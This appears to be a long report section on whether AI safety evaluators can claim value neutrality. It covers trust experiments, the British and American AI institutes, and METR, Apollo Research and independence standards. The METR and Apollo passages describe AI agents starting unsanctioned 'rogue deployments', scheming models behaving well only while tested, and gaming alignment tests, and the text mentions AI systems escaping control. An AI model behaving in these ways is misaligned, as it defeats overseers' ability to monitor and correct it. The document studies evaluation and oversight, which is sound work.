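Thürmer and colleagues tested stronger forms of advocacy. In July 2024, 491 Americans read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who explained research to the public. They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, against 5.65) but agreed about equally with both scientists' messages. In September 2025, another 636 people compared a scientist who had been arrested while blocking trains with one who taught and organised lectures. They rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, against 8.15 for the other scientist's. Trust in the activist's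 whole field also fell, from 5.52 to 5.13 out of 7.

These comparisons probably slightly exaggerate how much trust scientists lose by being activists. The non-activist scientist in the first experiment claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", and the one in the second openly answered questions with "evidence-based information". Some of the gap may therefore reflect approval of the non-activist rather than disapproval of the activist. Each participant also judged both scientists, which made the contrast easy to notice.

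Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, seem to have found that scientists can take a side without losing the public's trust. They gave 2,856 Americans a news story about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, in others he joined it, and in the rest no scientist appeared. Trust in environmental scientists in general was much the same in every version. People also trusted the scientist who joined at least as much as the one who only endorsed.

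The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Dablander and colleagues never asked people to rate a scientist who had stayed out of the protest, so they couldn't detect any trust their scientist lost just by supporting it. Their general question also covered a whole profession, and one stranger's behaviour may not change many people's opinion of a profession. Thürmer and colleagues did find an effect on trust in a field, but they asked about the scientist's own narrow specialty after an arrest. Together, the experiments suggest that activism slightly reduces trust in the scientist involved, more so if it is disruptive, and that it reduces trust in other scientists even less.

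Surveys show that many people want scientists to be involved in policy. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. Thürmer and colleagues cite a 2024 US survey in which 51% of respondents wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates, with support at 67% among Democrats but only 35% among Republicans.

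Approving of advocacy in general is different from trusting an advocate, though. Someone who tells a pollster that scientists should promote policies is probably imagining policies they like, and may react differently when a scientist proposes a reactor near their village.

### Stating the values behind a finding

Many philosophers want scientists to be open about their values so that readers can take them into account. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how this affects trust in *Values in environmental research*. They showed 494 Americans a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr Spence, about BPA, a chemical in plastics that some researchers suspect of harming health. Spence concluded either that BPA causes harm or that it doesn't. On some slides Spence also expressed a preference for protecting public health or for promoting economic growth, and on others Spence didn't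 mention values.

On average, stating a preference for economic growth lowered trust in Spence by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale, and stating a preference for public health lowered it by 0.46. Elliott and colleagues also divided the participants by their own preferences. The table shows the change in trust compared with when Spence said nothing about values, with statistically significant changes in bold.

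| Participant prefers | Spence prefers | Spence finds harm | Spence finds no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Public health | **−0.92** | −0.19 |
| Public health | Economic growth | **−0.67** | **−1.64** |
| Economic growth | Public health | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Economic growth | Economic growth | +0.10 | **−1.01** |

Even people who shared Spence's values sometimes trusted Spence less after learning of them. People who put public health first lost trust when they learned that Spence did too and had found that BPA was harmful. They seem to have suspected that Spence's values had influenced the finding. Their trust barely fell when Spence shared their priority but found no harm. Similarly, people who put economic growth first lost trust when Spence shared that priority and found no harm, but not when Spence shared it and found harm.

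In a second experiment, with 482 new participants, Spence recommended stronger or weaker regulation of BPA instead of reporting whether it was harmful. Stating a preference for economic growth still lowered trust, by 1.05 points. But stating a preference for public health no longer had a clear effect, and people who shared that preference trusted Spence about as much as if Spence had stated no preference, even when Spence called for stronger regulation. Many people apparently think values belong in a recommendation but not in a finding.

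This is awkward for certifiers, because a certificate sounds like a finding but people act on it as a recommendation. Evaluators who present a pass mark as part of the science may therefore make readers suspicious if they mention values, while those who openly present it as a judgment about acceptable risk may be able to mention values without raising suspicion. Nobody seems to have tested this with certificates.

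These results should be read with caution. Some of the groups had fewer than a hundred people, the participants were younger and more liberal than the country's population, and both experiments concerned the same chemical. Putting economic growth ahead of public health is also an unusually unattractive value for a health researcher to state. In *Values Disclosures and Trust in Science* (2022), Hicks and Lobato repeated the first experiment with a larger sample, and their results suggest that which values a scientist states matters more than whether the scientist states any.

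Elliott and colleagues also compared openness about values with silence, not with a claim to be neutral. In Scientific American's *Scientists Should Admit They Bring Personal Values to Their Work*, the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that scientists who insist on their neutrality will probably come across as inauthentic or even dishonest. She may be right, but the comparison doesn't show how people would react if Spence claimed to have no values, or if a newspaper later exposed Spence's values.

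Later research leaves open the possibility that some kinds of disclosure help. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, American adults read a first-person story in which a medical scientist explained the values behind developing AI for diagnosis. Readers who considered the scientist benevolent were more absorbed in the story and identified more with the scientist, and those who identified more were more likely to share the story's outlook. The researchers advise scientists to talk about altruistic motives instead of credentials. But these findings are correlations between the same readers' answers, and the readers may have liked the scientist for other reasons.

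An evaluator would usually disclose something much more specific than a motive or a general political priority. For example, "We set the limit at 1% because a wrong dose can kill a child" gives a reason readers can check against the case. It's quite possible that people would respect this more than Spence's bare preference for health over growth, but the experiments don't show whether they would.

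### How much depends on agreement?

Disagreement explains much of the lost trust. Zhang found large losses only among Trump supporters, and Alabrese and colleagues found the biggest penalties among people with opposing politics. In Thürmer and colleagues' second experiment, left-leaning participants lowered their ratings of the arrested scientist less. *How Values Guide Trust* (2025), an experiment on authorities that manage technological risks, also found that people's own values affected their responses.

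But experts who take a side can't count on gaining enough trust among people who agree with them to offset what they lose among opponents. *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden only slightly raised his supporters' trust in the journal. Thürmer and colleagues found that even participants who called themselves activists rated the arrested scientist's findings lower than the other scientist's, at 8.10 out of 10 compared with 8.88. Among everyone else, the ratings were 5.98 and 7.79. People who agree with an expert's cause may still prefer an expert who isn't campaigning for it.

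As the neutrality trap claims, value judgments can reduce trust among people who disagree with them, but the size of the loss varies enormously with the type of judgment. Most of Dave Wilson's posts caused no measurable loss, while *Nature*'s endorsement lowered trust by most of a standard deviation. Some of the loss also occurs among people who agree with the judgment.

Experts can also lose trust because people dislike their findings, even if they make no value judgment. In Elliott and colleagues' first experiment, participants trusted Spence 1.33 points more when Spence concluded that BPA was harmful than when Spence concluded that it wasn't. Neither statement of values changed trust by that much. If people react to AI in the same way, an evaluator who passes a chatbot will be trusted less than one who fails it, however neutral the report. Evaluators would then have a reason to be too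 strict, although the developer's fees also give them a reason to be too lenient.

Staying silent about values may not win over people who already distrust experts either. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, found that liberals generally trust scientists more than conservatives do, though the gap varies between scientific occupations. The same researchers tried five ways of raising conservatives' trust, each aimed at a possible reason for the distrust, but without success, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*.

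Almost all the experiments took place in the United States, which limits how far their results apply elsewhere. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 68 countries and in most of them found no credible link between people's politics and their trust in scientists. In some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. An evaluator's remark that sounds partisan in one country might therefore pass unnoticed in another.

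### What AI labels do to trust

There is far less evidence about trust in certificates than about trust in scientists. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that auditors had checked an AI system. The label made people more willing to trust and use AI whether the stakes were low or high, but the effect was stronger when they were high.

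That result is slightly worrying because the participants couldn't tell whether the label came from a careful auditor or a careless one. The survey therefore measured how much trust a label can attract rather than how much it deserves. If people rely on labels most when the stakes are highest, a label that covers less than they suppose will do the most damage in those cases. In the interviews, people said a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection but was less reassuring about how well the AI worked. Their caution was arguably justified, since the best-known AI certificate covers management rather than performance.

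Scharowski and colleagues didn't vary how the auditors chose their standard. Nobody reading the label learned that the auditors had weighed false alarms against missed dangers, or that a developer had written the rules. We therefore know that a label can raise trust, but not whether stating the values behind it would strengthen or weaken that effect.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, about seven in ten Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety. About half chose the government, and fewer than four in ten chose the companies that develop AI. Respondents could pick more than one, so many evidently want several bodies involved.

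The poll asked who should do the testing, not what people would think of the tester afterwards. It is evidence that people want independence and expertise, but not that they want value neutrality. People who don't want OpenAI to evaluate its own AI might be happy for an outside expert to declare that a 2% error rate is too high. They might also change their minds if the expert failed a chatbot they liked.

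### From one scientist to an institution

Study participants encountered Dave Wilson and Dr Spence only once, as strangers. An AI evaluator may publish dozens of reports over many years, and people can compare them. If it fails models from companies across the political spectrum for the same fault, readers have some evidence that it applies its values consistently. A run of verdicts that all suit one party would damage trust more than any single statement. Experiments that test a single message can't measure either effect.

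In Zhang's study, Trump supporters who already expected *Nature* to endorse someone lost less trust when they heard that it had. People may get used to an outspoken institution, so that each new statement lowers their trust less. Or expecting the endorsement may have lowered their trust before the experiment began. These explanations have very different implications for an evaluator deciding whether to speak out, and a single survey can't distinguish between them.

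*Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* compares 40 institutions by how political people thought they were and which way they seemed to lean. People tended to trust institutions less if they considered them politicised, even when the slant matched their own views. This fits the experiments, where allies also responded coolly. But people who distrust an institution for another reason, such as a bad experience with it, may be quicker to call it political, so distrust may partly cause the perception of politicisation.

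*Trust in scientific institutions and experts* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) uses five Finnish surveys, with 5,448 responses in all, from the first two years of the pandemic. Trust in the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, which helped to manage the response, stayed consistently high, while trust in the health ministry fell early on. Supporters of the right-wing Finns Party were less likely than others to trust either of them. An institute can evidently take part in very contentious decisions for two years and keep the trust of the public as a whole, though it may not keep the trust of every party's voters. The surveys don't show whether Finns Party supporters trusted the institute less because of its value judgments, the facts it reported or its closeness to the government.

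A government evaluator also can't assume that everyone will want it to stay neutral. In *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization*, Moynihan argues that Americans used to agree that politicising public services was bad, but now divide along party lines. He says Trump's supporters approved of purges of federal employees because they saw them as part of Trump's plan for governing. If he is right, an American AI institute that resists political instructions could lose some people's trust because it is trying to be impartial.

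The public is also only one of an evaluator's audiences, and often not the most important. The worst that participants in these experiments could do to an expert was give a low score. A minister can change an evaluator's threshold, as happened to NICE, and a developer can refuse to give an evaluator access to its next model. Companies and governments have money or policies at stake, so they may object to a failing grade even if they share all the values behind it. A developer might prefer an evaluator who states its values openly, because it can then predict what will pass. Surveys of the general public don't measure how governments and developers react, which may matter more than anything the surveys do measure.

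### Being trusted and deserving trust

Even a perfect experiment on trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this point in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, arguing that restoring trust is the wrong aim, because more trust in swindlers would be no improvement. We should want people to trust only those who are honest, competent and reliable.

Two evaluators might test the same drug-dose chatbot. One writes in a flat, technical style, never mentions values and runs 20 easy tests that the developer suggested. The other says it is very worried about poisonings, runs 5,000 hard tests and publishes them all. If people react as they did to Dr Spence, the second evaluator might well get the lower trust score, particularly if its results confirm that worry. A hospital that relied on the scores would then wrongly choose the evaluator with the weaker tests.

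Some of the loss of trust seen in the experiments was reasonable. An academic who posts fierce political messages may be more likely to shade a finding, and readers who know little else about the academic can reasonably consider that. Trump supporters' reaction to *Nature* is harder to defend. A political endorsement is some evidence that a journal is biased, but very little evidence that its editors are ignorant. Yet trust in the journal's knowledge fell further than trust in its impartiality, and people turned down information about vaccines during a surge in cases.

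Low trust can also be well founded. Cologna and colleagues point out that scientists have carried out unethical experiments on non-white people, which has made some groups less willing to take part in research. A scientist who responded by sounding more neutral would be treating these groups' caution as a communication problem, when it began as a sensible reaction to what scientists did.

The same distinction changes what an evaluator should conclude from Elliott and colleagues' results. If the evaluator relied partly on its values to decide whether the chatbot passed, readers need to know those values to judge the result, even if stating them lowers trust. If it does, a parent who would have wanted a stricter limit on wrong doses would trust the certificate more when the evaluator left its values out, despite having less reason to trust it.

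## How do AI safety institutes and independent evaluators handle the problem today?

The organisations that test the most capable AI models mostly don't certify them. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have narrowed their work to security. Among private evaluators, METR publishes evidence and its own judgment of the risk, while Apollo Research checks specific developer claims. Each approach reduces the number of value judgments the evaluator has to defend, but none eliminates them. Critics in 2026 have mostly asked whether evaluators are independent enough of AI companies, and much less about how evaluators decide which harms to look for.

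### Britain drops bias from the remit

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute didn't offer certificates. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, staff called the science "too nascent" for an evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

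They tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether models could act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well safeguards held up. They also studied effects on society, such as how much a model can manipulate people's beliefs. Their general rule was to focus on the risks with "the greatest potential for harm", particularly where government has special expertise. The rule is sensible, but it is also a value judgment, because it puts a small chance of a nerve gas attack ahead of a near-certainty that thousands of job applicants will get slightly worse treatment. Someone who cares most about fairness might rank them differently.

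On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of his department. He also mentioned that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

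Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). He was partly right, since the institute's published list of test areas didn't mention bias, but Sunak had promised work on bias and the institute had a team studying effects on society.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, worried that nobody would pick up the abandoned work and warned that scandals over biased AI could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the government risked "outsourcing those critical decisions" to the biggest internet platforms. AI Now, an American research organisation, objected instead to the institute's closer ties with defence, where it thought using AI models would itself create security risks.

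Dudfield had a point, since a harm still matters when a government institute stops measuring it, and developers will then decide for themselves how much of it to tolerate. Defining "security" also requires a value judgment. Kyle counted fraud as a security risk but not discrimination, although a family wrongly refused a mortgage may lose more than a man cheated out of £200. But he made the choice openly, in a letter to Parliament, and an elected minister has a better claim to make it than the institute's staff. The danger is that people will read a reassuring report from the institute years later without knowing that it didn't cover bias.

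### The American institute moves towards the White House

A few months later, in June 2025, the US Commerce Department made a similar change to its AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

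The second year went badly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

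In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, two former officials were telling the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources were anonymous, and their accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is.

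Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Neither news report gives an example of this. But CAISSI can be completely independent of OpenAI and still work for people with a strong interest in the results. The job of President Trump's new AI czar, Jay Clayton, is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, so a finding that the best American model is dangerous would be awkward for the administration. Outsiders also can't check for softened findings in reports that the centre no longer publishes.

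### Did narrowing to security protect them?

Dropping the subjects that divide the parties didn't protect the American centre. It might have made the centre less of a target, but within eighteen months the centre had lost two directors, its publications and perhaps some of its autonomy. The centre hadn't avoided politics entirely, since it had tested Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party narratives, but nobody has suggested that this test caused its troubles.

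The British institute seems to be in better shape, but it is hard to attribute that to its narrower new remit. It survived a change of government in July 2024, before the remit was narrowed. Both governments wanted an AI institute, so it never faced a hostile one.

The focus on security may even have made the American centre more attractive to politicians who wanted to control it. Congress could close the Office of Technology Assessment partly because few members needed it from day to day. By contrast, CAISI's tests are part of the administration's plans for checking advanced models before release, so a White House that takes those plans seriously has an obvious reason to want the testers nearby. Some people who spoke to the Associated Press thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, but the centre could lose autonomy even as it gains influence.

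CAISI is also small, so even if it chooses its subjects carefully, it has much less bargaining power than Allen Astin's staff, who helped save his job in 1953 by threatening to leave.

### METR publishes its evidence and a judgment

METR, the research non-profit that tested Claude Opus 5.5, doesn't give models a pass mark. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

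It organised the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It predicted that this would change within months.

This is close to what Jeffrey wanted from scientists. METR described the risk and left companies, governments and readers to decide whether it was acceptable. But METR still made some value judgments. It chose to study rogue deployments rather than, say, whether the companies' models treat people fairly. It also had to decide how hard a deployment must be to shut down before readers should worry, and its word "plausibly" could mean anything from a slim chance to a strong one.

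METR was also unusually frank in admitting that its dependence on good working relationships with AI companies affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies wanted to remove information. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, although a customer choosing between two of them might have found those comparisons the most useful part of the report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. A careful evaluator shouldn't publish claims it can't defend, but METR also decided what was relevant, and a reader with other concerns might have decided differently.

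METR's terms with companies have varied a lot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers when a removal mattered.

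| METR's work | What companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May report on four companies | Withdraw silently before approving the release of their information, or redact it | Four companies stayed, and some supporting details came out |
| October review for Anthropic | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic did neither, and METR kept its conclusions |
| November assessment of Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

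The most troubling of these terms lets a company withdraw without public disclosure. If a fifth company had joined the May exercise and left when the results looked bad, readers would not know.

### When METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR has criticised companies despite depending on their goodwill. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report's evidence didn't support this. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and a certificate would have recorded that agreement without the criticism.

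The later disagreement was about a report from August 2026, in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

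In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

More measurement would help, but probably not enough. By October, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. One analysis of benchmark scores put the speedup at 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With a range that wide, deciding whether to act as if the threshold had been crossed means weighing a false alarm against a missed warning. If the chance is about even, waiting makes sense only if a false alarm would be worse. People set early warning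 thresholds because they usually think a missed warning would be worse, which favours METR's reading.

The public can't check much of this. METR said the redactions left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If faster AI development is itself the danger, a company that publishes everything could add to it by speeding up its rivals, but publishing little means asking the public for trust. Anthropic's decision to redact was partly a value judgment, and it also suited the company's commercial interests.

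### Apollo Research checks claims

Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", which roughly means an AI secretly pursuing aims its developer doesn't want. It argues that testing the finished model won't be enough, because a scheming model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. It wants outside evaluators either to examine the training process or to verify the developer's own safety claims. In May, Apollo Research (2026) added that evaluators would need deeper access for this, including to the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives outside evaluators the similar role of supplying extra evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

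In November 2026 Apollo began trying this at OpenAI, with a team of six for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

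Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

This has an advantage over asking whether a model is "aligned", because a developer's specific claim can be proved wrong. One clear case of a model sabotaging its overseers would disprove the third claim, though proving it true is much harder. Suppose Apollo examined a random sample of 10,000 sessions and found no attempts. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300 attempts a day at a company that ran a million sessions daily. Apollo or its readers would have to decide whether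 that was close enough to none. They would also have to decide what counts as "strong" and "detectable".

The word "subversion" involves a larger value judgment. Apollo assesses whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. If OpenAI told a model to hide a fault from regulators and it obeyed, that would not count as subversion, and all four claims could still be true. Apollo has good reason to start with loyalty to the developer, since nobody can safely run a system that secretly works against its operators. But this assessment isn't designed to judge whether the developer's intentions are good.

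### Cotra's case for evidence first

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued in September that people were talking about verification too soon. She works at METR but was giving her own views. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before anyone can verify a safety claim, the claim has to be precise enough to be false.
2. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for that, and no company makes claims that cover all the important questions.
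3. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk. A model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to game such tests.
4. So outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them, much as other scientists do.
5. They should publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that readers can reach their own conclusions.

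Publication would let rival companies learn from each other's methods, which is otherwise hard for social and legal reasons. It would bring outside scientists into the discussion. It would also let people check the evaluators' work, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if that evaluator had to show its evidence.

The second step is the strongest objection to verifying claims, even claims as specific as the ones Apollo is checking. Anyone who starts from a list of claims is likely to miss whatever isn't on it. The auditors at Rana Plaza checked what they had agreed to check, which didn't include the building. An investigator who picked her own questions would have had a better chance of noticing that nobody had asked about the columns.

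But the two approaches overlap. Apollo will publish its methods and limitations, and it will have to produce new evidence to check its four claims. Cotra's approach also depends on companies allowing publication. Six weeks after her essay, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most of its best evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra as concluding from that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Most readers could not check this conclusion from the public version.

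Evidence can't settle every question in Cotra's plan either. She wants shared standards that eventually reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", and somebody will have to choose that level. She is open about how much this depends on who takes part. Outside scientists could suffer from a catastrophe but have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, so she expects that including them would lead to standards with "very different tradeoffs between safety and speed". She is probably right, so the choice of participants would partly determine how much risk counts as acceptable. Her evidence would also mostly be about losing control of AI, because she considers that risk urgent, while an equally open scientist who worried more about discrimination would investigate other things.

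### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

Calls for outside evaluation grew quickly in September 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems escaped their makers' control. Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the access of an employee. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact. Signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether they do.

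Much of the pledge's meaning depends on how "independent" is defined. Anthropic believes evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It has started to give a METR team employee-like access, and it also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic. But the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients, so Accenture has an interest in Claude's success and counts as independent only under some definitions.

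On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (an AI research non-profit) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). It presented these as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thinks that may well be true and praises the choice of assessors, but says the access falls short of what Altman had pledged. For example, METR will be able to set its own priorities within one large training run, but OpenAI chose the run. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make OpenAI's models safer, but most people wouldn't expect an independent assessment to mean help with debugging.

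### How independent is independent?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, had tried to answer this before the accord. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted:

- **Independence.** No AI company should own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control.
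- **Different viewpoints.** Companies should embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies should redact only for limited reasons, such as security and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
- **Protection.** Companies shouldn't be able to punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off their funding.
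- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar work can see.

If Accenture's other business with Anthropic is significant enough, it would probably rule Accenture out under the first condition. The third condition is also stricter than most of what METR has obtained so far.

Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members don't look independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation and has given heavily to AI safety. Those charities fund the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. He asks how people would react if charities tied to oil investors paid the inspectors of oil companies. He also uses a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest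 policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

Members of the forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, their standard for independent evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he replied that it was full of loopholes. For example, its checklist covers evaluators who currently work for the company, but not those who left last month or hope to join next month. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment. METR disclosed this, but the correct answer to the checklist question was still "no". By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

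He found a similar gap for competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire keep assessing OpenAI. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

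These are good criticisms, and most of the problems would be easy to fix. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat gives some reason to think that fixing them would matter, since auditors there reported more honestly when the factories no longer chose and paid them. But the forum would struggle to exclude everyone with a recent connection to an AI company, because few other people know how a large training run works. It is also unclear how funding would bias the findings. A donor with shares in Anthropic might prefer reassuring findings, while a charity that fears an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming ones. METR has also published unwelcome conclusions about companies whose cooperation it needs. Bak-Coleman would answer that the appearance of influence damages public trust whatever the direction of the bias, and he is probably right about that.

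His objection about future access is the hardest for any rule to address. An evaluator that wants to be invited back next year has a reason to soften its criticism this year, even if it takes no money and employs nobody with a conflict of interest. METR effectively admitted this in May. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't help much, because the company could still choose not to invite the evaluator again.

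### What the argument about independence leaves out

Even if the forum closed every loophole, its rules about shares, jobs and donors would not help anyone choose between a civil rights group and a group worried about human extinction. Both could qualify as fully independent, work honestly and apply their methods impartially. But the first would test whether a company's model discriminates against people, and the second would test whether it could escape control. The company could commission and publish whichever report it preferred.

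This may be one reason so many people could sign the forum's letter. The signers included Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and Daniel Kokotajlo, known for forecasting how AI might take over the world. These two would probably choose very different tests, but they could both support independence without agreeing on which dangers matter most.

The condition about different viewpoints comes closest to addressing values, since it calls for several organisations across a range of "priority risk areas". But somebody has to set the priorities, and companies choose whom to embed. OpenAI chose to focus its first assessments on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which are important subjects and perhaps the right ones to start with.

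Bak-Coleman's complaint isn't entirely about money either. He calls the claim that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank", while many of the evaluators he criticises take the danger seriously enough to spend their careers on it. Even if they all found donors with no connection to AI, they would presumably keep testing for loss of control, which he would presumably still consider the wrong thing to look for.

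## What can an evaluator do instead of claiming neutrality?

Independence rules don't settle which values an evaluator should apply. Instead of claiming to have no values, an evaluator can publish measurements without a pass mark, certify how the developer manages risk, apply a standard that states its values, give separate verdicts for people with different values, or take its values from the public. People have tried all five, mostly outside AI, and each has different problems.

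Suppose an evaluator asks a medical chatbot 2,000 questions about drug doses, 1,500 in English and 500 in Spanish. The chatbot gives 12 dangerous answers, six in each language, and refuses to answer 140 questions. Nurses who look up the same questions in a printed guide make dangerous mistakes on 20 of them and find no answer to 40. The chatbot could then receive any of these certificates:

| Approach | What the certificate says | Who makes the value judgment |
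|---|---|---|
| Measure only | "The chatbot gave dangerous answers to 0.4% of questions in English and 1.2% in Spanish. It refused to answer 7% of all questions." | Each reader |
| Certify the management | "The developer's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. Scope: development of medical chatbots." | Mostly the developer |
| Name the values | "Meets the Open Access Standard, which puts availability first and allows up to 1% dangerous answers and 10% refusals." | The certifier |
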